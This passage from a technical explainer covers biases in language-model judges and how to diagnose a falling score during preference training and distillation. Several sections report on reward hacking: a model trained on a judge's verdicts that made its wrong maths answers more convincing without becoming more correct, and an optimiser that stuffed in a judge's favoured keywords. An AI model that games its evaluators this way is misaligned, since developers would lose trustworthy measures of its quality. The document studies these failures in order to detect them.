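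Judging each pair in only one order can also create a false decline. If the student's answer moved from the favoured position to the other between checkpoints, its win rate would fall from 87 to 37 per cent without any change in the answers. Judging each pair in both orders prevents this but does not recover the lost information. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent by letting the judge declare a tie and asking it to compare the summaries on each criterion separately.

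### Length and style

When Zarei and colleagues let the summarising models choose their own length, the longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. That share fell to 57 per cent when they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, separated length from content by adding authoritative-sounding phrases that contained no new information. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the padded answer every time. It also always preferred an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content without it. But it marked answers down for obvious filler, so the bias was towards answers that appeared to have substance.

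Across 15 judges, this bias was strong in several cheap models and close to zero in most of the strongest ones. The researchers estimated it as an amount c added to the difference in quality between a padded answer and a plain one. If the padded answer is worse by 1 unit, the probability that it wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−(c − 1))).

A judge with no bias would choose it 27 per cent of the time. A judge with the bias estimated for Llama-3.1-8B (1.78) would choose it 69 per cent of the time, and one with the bias estimated for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.05) would choose it 28 per cent.

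DPO often lengthens a student's answers, so a judge that scores elaborate answers higher can hide a decline in quality. Its scores can also fall when a later checkpoint writes more concisely without losing anything useful. A judge that scores certain formatting higher can mislead in the same two ways.

More verdicts from the same judge will not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a preference for padding. Raising the estimated quality of every padded answer by one unit while lowering c, the estimated preference for padding, by one leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. A developer can measure the bias by asking the judge to compare plain and padded versions of the same answer.

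Automatically correcting for length is risky because length is sometimes a sign of quality. A correction based on known verdicts raised the judge's agreement with people from 58 to 86 per cent on one set of questions designed to make bad answers look attractive. But correcting for length made it harder to identify the best summaries in a set where people also tended to prefer longer ones.

### Text like the judge's own

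Judges may also favour text from their own model family. But a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared how much support each family's answers received from that family's judge and from the other three judges. On average, the same-family judge gave 6.7 percentage points more support, even though no judge assessed its own answers.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' bias towards answers from their own model family. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in those answers as to tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this probability reduced the bias by 61 per cent, although that does not prove that familiarity caused it.

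Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names made little difference. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that some of its ten judges scored their own text higher and others scored it lower, and the apparent self-preference disappeared after controls for other differences.

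This bias matters in distillation because training makes the student's text more like the teacher's. If the teacher is also the judge and gives higher scores to text it assigns high probability, part of its score measures the same thing as the distillation loss. The score could then keep rising after the answers start getting worse. With a judge from the starting model's family, scores could instead fall simply because the student has moved away from that family's style.

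### When the judge also supplied the training signal

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour students that learned from them in *Preference Leakage*. They trained students on data from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under that teacher and another judge. If the teacher gives it 60 per cent and the other judge gives it 40, the leakage is 20 per cent, because 60 is 20 per cent above the average of 50.

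For a Mistral 7B student and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, leakage averaged 23.6 per cent when the student imitated the teacher's answers, but was only 5.2 per cent when it trained with DPO on the teacher's preferences, which is closer to the invented run. Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so using the teacher as judge does not always cause a large bias.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help. Style seems to be part of the cause, since rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style reduced leakage from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent in a later test on the GPT and Gemini pair. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

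These experiments compared fully trained students, so they do not show how leakage changes during training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested a model before and after it was trained on a judge's verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. The model's wrong answers had become more persuasive. In a smaller sample, the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89 per cent of those it gave afterwards.

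Repeating the training with rewards based on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts raised accuracy by about 3 points and hardly changed the judge's pass rate. The false improvement therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts.

A judge used in training is unreliable for detecting over-optimisation because its score may rise whether the answers have improved or have only become better at earning high scores from it. A fall in its score would still be a warning, but a steady or rising score would be little reassurance. A judge that took no part in training is more informative because the student has had no direct opportunity to learn what it scores highly.

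### An optimiser that learned the judge's keywords

A judge can also be exploited without training a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions to earn a higher score. In a system for reviewing documents, the judge gave too much weight to certain keywords in explanations, so the optimiser made the reviewing model begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model was no better at finding faults in the documents.

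Wahi also tried to improve a judge that scored code from 1 to 5. The table shows six versions of its prompt, tested on the same 54 code repositories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Scores that matched exactly | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with certain memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
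| 4 | Checking steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the scoring rules achieved nothing, but that having the judge explain its score before giving it worked. The second conclusion is less certain, because the final prompt matched the reference scores on only three more repositories than the original prompt did. The reference scores are also imperfect, since senior engineers scored 15 repositories and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39.

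The judge matched 80 per cent of the scores on a subset of 15 repositories used for tuning, and 51.9 per cent on the full set. Some of this drop may come from the different source of the labels. But a developer would also expect a drop after adjusting a judge's prompt to fit a few examples, so a calibrated judge also needs to be tested on held-out examples.

### Preference training on AI-sounding text

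In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a small Chinese model's essays sound less like typical AI writing. One automatic metric measured how much an essay's rhythm, when read aloud by software, differed from that of human writing. Choosing essays by this metric improved their scores on it, but a human rater preferred the chosen essay in only 8 of 16 pairs, and a language-model judge preferred it in 9. Another reward, combining 18 text features, also failed a held-out test.

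Qian then used DPO to train the student directly on the judge's preferences. The judge compared each pair in both orders and gave consistent verdicts about 80 per cent of the time, and Qian trained on 89 of the consistent pairs. On 24 new pairs from eight held-out prompts, the trained student beat the starting model 18 times, lost twice and tied four times, a win rate of 83.3 per cent with each tie counted as half a win.

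This is a large improvement, but the same judge model supplied both the training labels and the test verdicts. The judge also tended to pick shorter essays, and training had reduced the median length from 237 to 151 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. On the 16 pairs where the essays differed in length by no more than 100 characters, the win rate was 76.5 per cent, so brevity is unlikely to explain the whole result.

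When Qian trained on 240 pairs, in which the judge again tended to choose the shorter essay, the median essay length fell to 75 characters. A length limit set before the experiment ruled this student out, so the judge never compared its essays with the starting model's, and it is unclear whether the win rate would have revealed the drop in length. Adding a small imitation loss on the preferred essays brought the median back to 156 characters, with a win rate of 77.1 per cent.

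### Scoring again with unrelated judges

A developer can reduce the risk of a shared bias by scoring the same answers with judges from other model families. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* after training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5.4's scores. The model learned both to write better answers and to predict the scores they would get. The table shows how much its quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose during training.

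| Judge | HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, used in training | +0.060 | +0.004 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.036 | +0.015 | +0.027 | +0.016 |

The student improved on every benchmark according to all three judges. GPT-5.4's scores showed the largest gain on HelpSteer2 but the smallest on the other three, so the student had probably not just learned GPT-5.4's preferences. Zhang and colleagues caution that the results show agreement between models, not with people. They also ran the training only once, with 160 examples, so a longer run might have ended differently.

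Unrelated judges can share the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on items with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Agreement between judges therefore makes it less likely that one judge's quirk produced the result, but does not rule out a bias they share, such as a preference for elaborate answers. Disagreement can be more useful, because if the training judge's score rises while outside judges' scores fall, over-optimisation towards the training judge is a likely explanation.

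### Human ratings and checkable tasks

People could replace the judge, but they often disagree with each other. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. General-purpose judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. If answers A and B each win half the time, a kappa of 0.17 means that the judge and the human votes agree on about 58 per cent of comparisons. The researchers scored only 0.2 when they judged 200 questions themselves, so much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

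Averages over many comparisons are more reliable than single verdicts. Lushtaku and colleagues used their default judge to estimate Elo ratings for 20 models, which summarise how often each model beats others. The estimates differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. An error of that size would make one of two equally good models appear to win 58 per cent of the time instead of 50, a difference nearly as large as the full decline in the invented run. Errors may partly cancel when the judge compares checkpoints of one student, but Lushtaku and colleagues did not test this.

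Human raters can notice faults that a judge misses. One of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while an expert gave it 1 because it would eventually run out of memory and crash. But people are biased too, for example towards longer summaries, so they should also compare answers in both orders and without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

When a task has checkable answers, its outputs can be scored without a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) used a judge's feedback to revise computer-read tables eight times, then compared each version with the correct table. Some revisions were better, but the judge's scores did not reliably identify them. But such a check covers only what it measures. Cui and colleagues' marking software accepted answers that never ended, and scores on Qian's rhythm metric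 improved although readers could not detect a difference.

Checkable tasks can also show whether a judge is competent to assess a subject. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) examined judges that write their own answer before assessing another, as Arena-Hard's does. On a task the judge could not solve, writing an answer first made the results worse, because the judge compared other answers with its own wrong one. Before relying on a judge, a developer can give it similar problems to solve and mark its answers against checks it has not seen.

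## Finding the cause of a falling score

A student's score may fall late in training because of over-optimisation, but noise, a biased judge, ordinary overfitting or a mismatched stopping token can produce a similar curve. Each cause needs a different remedy. A developer can narrow down the cause by measuring saved checkpoints, and most of these measurements need no further training.

### Scoring every checkpoint in the same way

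The procedure has to start before training does, because nobody can score a checkpoint that was never saved.

1. Save checkpoints at short intervals, including the starting model.
2. Set aside two groups of prompts, one for finding the peak and one for confirming it, and some preference pairs for measuring held-out loss.
3. Fix the prompt template, sampling temperature, length limit and marking software.
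4. Have every checkpoint answer the same prompts, and keep the answers so that other judges can score them later.
5. Score the answers with a judge that took no part in training, in both orders to limit the judge's position bias. Keep separate scores for different kinds of task, since these can peak at different times.
6. Plot the score against the training loss, the held-out loss and the KL divergence from the reference model.

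The third step prevents a change in measurement from looking like a change in the student. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that testing a student with a different template could by itself shorten its answers. Their two ways of scoring answers also gave different estimates of how much long, redundant endings had lowered the student's score.

To estimate the KL divergence, the developer takes each answer the student has written, calculates log π(y) − log π_ref(y) and averages the results. This measures how far the student has drifted, which the training loss does not, and the training loss is in any case a poor predictor of the win rate. For the invented run, suppose the extra measurements are as follows:

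| Checkpoint (invented run) | Training loss | Held-out loss | KL from reference | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 6 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 14 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 25 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 38 | 53% |

Before looking for a cause, the developer should check that the win rate really fell. The held-out loss is still falling at checkpoint 5, so overfitting to the training pairs is not the obvious explanation. The student has also drifted much further since its win rate peaked.

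### Whether the fall is larger than the noise

The standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on each win rate comes from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. If the results for two checkpoints are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The fall from 62 to 59 per cent is less than one standard error, while the fall from 62 to 53 per cent is about 2.6 standard errors.

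The results are not really independent, because both checkpoints answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to win and others hard, whichever checkpoint answers. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by looking at how the result changed on each prompt. Suppose the 400 prompts divide like this:

| | Checkpoint 5 wins | Checkpoint 5 loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint 3 wins | 178 | 70 |
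| Checkpoint 3 loses | 34 | 118 |

The result changed on 104 prompts, with 70 wins becoming losses and 34 losses becoming wins. If the two checkpoints' results had been unrelated, about 197 would have changed. The standard error of the paired difference is √(104 − 36²/400)/400, or 2.5 points, so the nine-point fall is 3.6 standard errors. This agrees with a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. Pairing reduces the variance more when the results agree more closely. It halves the variance here, and reduced it by a third in an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

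The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the checkpoints were equally good, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of at least 70 losses in 104 changes would be about 0.0003.

A student's answers to the same prompt also vary in quality by chance. Averaging over several answers per prompt or over neighbouring checkpoints reduces this noise. In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same starting point differed by 1.7 standard errors on 500 software problems. Averaging each model over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that averaging over checkpoints improved predictions of larger models' performance on 20 of 30 tasks. However, averaging over checkpoints can blur a peak that lasts only one or two checkpoints.

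Five checkpoints make ten pairs, so one pair may differ noticeably by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as using paired comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by ten. At the resulting threshold of 0.005, the fall from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 5 is still significant, but the three-point fall to checkpoint 4 is not. Even without a correction, a developer would need about 1,100 prompts for three points to equal two paired standard errors.

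These calculations assume the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question provide much less information than ten different questions, so the developer should treat them as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the unpaired standard error of 3.5 points were half its true value, the nine-point fall would be only 1.3 standard errors. The paper also uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a large measured difference points to a fault in the evaluation.

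### Why the best checkpoint needs a second test

The checkpoint with the highest score probably owes some of that score to luck. Suppose all four trained checkpoints had a true win rate of 57 per cent and independent errors of 2.5 points. The best of them would score about 59.5 per cent on average, and a developer would see a peak that wasn't real. Testing them on the same prompts reduces this effect, because they share some of the luck, but does not remove it.

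Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics. They chose the most accurate checkpoint using half of the test questions, then compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the questions used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the others, so nearly all of its apparent advantage was luck. The runs were supervised and short, with at most 756 updates, so they do not rule out larger, genuine peaks in preference training.

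The luck that helps a model get selected also exaggerates any later fall in its score. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, studied developers who pick the best model on a set of prompts, train it further and compare the two versions on the same prompts. The first version's score is inflated, so the update looks worse than it is, by between 1.07 and 1.75 percentage points in their experiments. This bias helps developers avoid approving bad updates, but it causes false alarms when they are looking for over-optimisation.

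The remedy is to choose the peak checkpoint on one set of prompts, then score it and the last checkpoint on a second set. If checkpoint 3 wins 60 per cent of the new comparisons and checkpoint 5 wins 54 per cent, the best estimate of the fall is six points instead of nine. When prompts are scarce, a developer can adapt the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). This method splits the prompts many times, uses one part of each split to weigh the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results.

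Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss doesn't require a judge, but it can be unreliable. In Chang and colleagues' runs, this method gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than the final checkpoint's. In *TrialJev* (2026), which trained models to match patients with clinical trials, the held-out loss usually reached its minimum and then rose while accuracy stayed about the same. With only 15 patients in the held-out group, the loss in one run swung between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint.

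### Falling entropy and shrinking top-10 probability

Judging every checkpoint is expensive, so a cheaper signal would help a developer choose which ones to judge. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) proposes two, both based on the student's ten most likely tokens at each step. The first is the entropy of these tokens, calculated with base-2 logarithms. The second is their total probability, or top-10 mass. The table shows an invented example.

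| State of the student | Likeliest token | Each of the next nine | Entropy | Top-10 mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.11 | 0.96 |
| Too concentrated | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Too diffuse | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2.69 | 0.70 |

In the second row, entropy has collapsed but the top-10 mass looks normal. In the third, entropy has risen, but 30 per cent of the tokens the student picks now come from outside the top ten. A developer who tracked only entropy or only top-10 mass would miss one of these failures.

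Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters for one epoch, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They tried six settings for each loss. They then used a reward model to compare the students' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models.

With DPO and IPO, the preferred answers became less likely throughout training. Entropy rose at first, as other reasonable tokens gained probability, and the win rate rose with it. Entropy then began to fall, often at about the same time as the win rate. The researchers think this happened because the tokens of the preferred answers had become too unlikely, leaving a few others to dominate. The squeezing effect described in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, where the most likely tokens gain most of the lost probability, would have the same result.

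The hinge-loss students failed differently. Their entropy kept rising, their top-10 mass shrank, and their answers became more random. This may cause a student to switch languages in the middle of an answer.

This is good evidence that the indicators can accompany a decline, but weaker evidence that they can predict one. The researchers matched the turning points after the runs had finished, and their word "often" allows for exceptions. They suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold but don't give a value. All the win rates also came from a single reward model.

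*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) later reported the opposite pattern in Pythia students trained by reinforcement learning. Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the stable ones. The two studies are not closely comparable, because this one rewarded entropy directly during training and measured it from the probability of whole answers instead of the top ten tokens. But a developer can't assume that falling entropy is always bad or that rising entropy is always safe.

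Results from on-policy distillation give some support to the original warning. When Luo and colleagues' student models for mathematics collapsed into repetition, the probability they gave to their own tokens rose sharply, as it would if entropy fell. It is probably best to look for a sudden change in either indicator's trend, then judge the checkpoints before and after it.

### Cheap checks on the answers

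Some failures are visible in the stored answers without a judge. Four measurements cover the most common ones:

- **Length:** the median number of tokens, along with the shortest and longest tenth of answers.
- **Truncation:** the share of answers that reach the length limit without finishing.
- **Repetition:** the share of long answers whose endings compress to a small fraction of their size.
- **Diversity:** the number of different word sequences divided by the total number. "The cat sat on the cat" has six words, four of them different, so its score for single words is 0.67.

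A developer should compare each figure with its value early in the run. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, 10 to 20 per cent of answers to held-out problems already reached the limit while accuracy was still improving, so only the later jump indicated a problem.

These checks are useful even when the score is rising. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), one student's task scores improved modestly while its answers became much longer, more repetitive and more often truncated. Diversity is harder to interpret, because in Shi and colleagues' DPO and IPO runs the variety of word sequences kept growing after the win rate started to fall. The students were using a wider range of words, but some of those words were irrelevant.

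It can also help to check whether the probability of the preferred answers has risen above the reference model's. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings and found this a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than the margin or the preference accuracy. However, Rafailov and colleagues' students improved for a while as the preferred answers became less likely, so the guide may not carry over from tool use to writing.

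### Causes that look alike

Several other problems can lower a score or stop it from rising. For each one, the table lists the evidence it would leave and a change that should help if the diagnosis is right.

| Cause | Evidence it would leave | Change that should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-optimisation | Held-out loss still falling; unrelated judges and people agree that answers are worse | An earlier stop, a better teacher or a different loss |
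| Judge error | Other judges and people find no decline; verdicts follow length, order or style | Another judge for the same answers |
| Ordinary overfitting | Training loss falls but held-out loss rises; answers to training prompts stay good | Fresh prompts, with the same number of updates |
| Student too small | Training and held-out loss both level off early; other skills may get worse | A larger student with the same data |
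| Learning rate too high | Sudden jumps in loss or KL; repeated runs end very differently | A lower rate, compared at equal KL |
| Prompt-format mismatch | Answers run on or contain stray markers; scores depend heavily on the template | Matching templates and stopping tokens |
| Vanishing learning signal | Loss and score level off early; gradients shrink while much of the loss remains | A teacher closer to the student |

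Overfitting can be easier to see if the developer measures held-out loss separately for different types of token. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a model's mathematics accuracy peaked after about 50 epochs on the same data and then fell sharply. Its loss on predictable tokens stayed close to zero, while its loss on uncertain tokens fell and then rose. An average over all tokens would have partly hidden that rise.

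A prompt-format mismatch can look very much like a student exploiting its teacher. Models end an answer with a special stopping token, and Yang and colleagues found that base models often use a different one from the chat models that serve as their teachers. Suppose that at the end of an answer, the student gives stopping token A a probability of 0.80, while the teacher gives A 0.01 and stopping token B 0.85. The student's advantage for token A is ln(0.01/0.80), or −4.4, so training discourages the student from stopping even though the teacher would probably stop there too.

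This happened to their Qwen3 student. The probability of its own stopping token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero, and the student could not learn the teacher's stopping token because it almost never wrote it. Many answers reached the correct result early and then continued until they hit the length limit. Setting the software to accept either token did not help. Adding the two tokens' probabilities together in the loss did help, because the advantage in the example then becomes ln(0.86/0.80), or +0.07.

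The same correction worked for students from the Llama and Gemma families, but a student from the K2-Horizon family still collapsed late in training. A developer should therefore correct the stopping tokens first and then check whether any collapse remains. DPO students can also lose the ability to stop. *TD-DPO* (2026) found this by measuring how likely a student was to end its answer in the right place.

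### When the learning signal vanishes

A vanishing learning signal makes scores stall more often than fall, but the two are easy to confuse when the scores are noisy. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven student–teacher pairs over 200 updates. The table shows three of these pairs, all with the same 1.5-billion-parameter student learning mathematics.

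| Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of gap to teacher closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JustRL-1.5B | 96.3% | 12.0 | 70.7% |
| Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 15.6% |

JustRL is the student itself after reinforcement learning, while the other two teachers are larger models. With the larger teachers, the loss soon stopped falling and later rose a little, and the student's accuracy levelled off well below the teacher's.

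To measure the learning signal, the researchers divided the squared size of the gradient by twice the remaining loss:

μ = ‖g‖² / (2L).

In an idealised version of training with very small steps, the loss shrinks at a rate of 2μ, apart from the effect of changes in the text the student writes. With the larger teachers, μ dropped about tenfold while over 60 per cent of the loss remained. Because μ depends on the square of the gradient, the gradient needs to shrink only to about a third of its size to cause this drop. Most training software already records the loss and the gradient, so the check takes almost no extra work, although the recorded gradient includes sampling noise.

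Zhao and colleagues don't know why the gradient weakens. The student may be unable to represent what a larger teacher does, or it may be able to but never learn to with this kind of training. First training the student to imitate the teacher's written answers did not help. Separating the two explanations would require a larger student and a longer run with different learning rates. In either case, the stall differs from over-optimisation because the student is no longer getting closer to its teacher.

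### Experiments that separate the causes

Changing the judge is the cheapest experiment because it reuses the stored answers. If judges from other model families also prefer checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 5, the developer can move on to experiments that need new training runs. If they do not, retraining the student could waste money.

The developer can confirm a peak by repeating the run with a new random seed, stopping where the first run peaked and scoring the resulting model on the second set of prompts. A higher score than the full run's would justify stopping earlier, but it would do little to explain the peak, because overfitting, over-optimisation and a high learning rate would all produce the same result.

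To test whether repetition is causing the decline, the developer can replace repeated examples with ones built from new prompts, keeping the same teacher and number of updates. If the decline disappears, repetition was probably the cause. If it remains, the student is more likely to be learning the teacher's faults, or drifting because the loss has no stopping point.

Changing the teacher helps to show whether the labels or the loss caused the decline. The developer can have a stronger model or people relabel the same pairs, so that only the labels differ. If the decline disappears, it came largely from the old labels. If it persists, the developer can keep the labels fixed and change the loss. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO students' win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly,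 while those of students trained with a more pessimistic method rose and then levelled off. This is evidence that the loss was a cause, though repeated passes over the data may have contributed.

The learning rate is harder to test fairly, because a lower rate also makes the student drift less in the same number of updates. Çağatan and Akgün's 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter students over-optimised at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but either smaller steps or less drift could explain the difference. Their 2.8-billion-parameter student over-optimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. They ran each setting only once.

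A developer should therefore compare runs at equal KL. In the invented run, checkpoint 5 wins 53 per cent at a KL of 38. A second run with a third of the learning rate would need more updates to drift that far. If it also wins about 53 per cent at that KL, the drift is the more likely problem, and a lower rate only postpones the fall in quality. If it still wins 61 per cent, the original steps were too large. Equal KL doesn't guarantee that the two students changed in the same way, so it helps to compare them at several KL values.

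A rising held-out loss would count against over-optimisation, and so would a score that recovers when the developer corrects the template without changing the student's weights. The strongest evidence against it would come from directly comparing the answers of checkpoints 3 and 5 to new prompts, using unrelated judges and people who don't know which checkpoint wrote each answer. If checkpoint 5 won about half of a large number of these comparisons, there would be little reason to think its answers had become worse.
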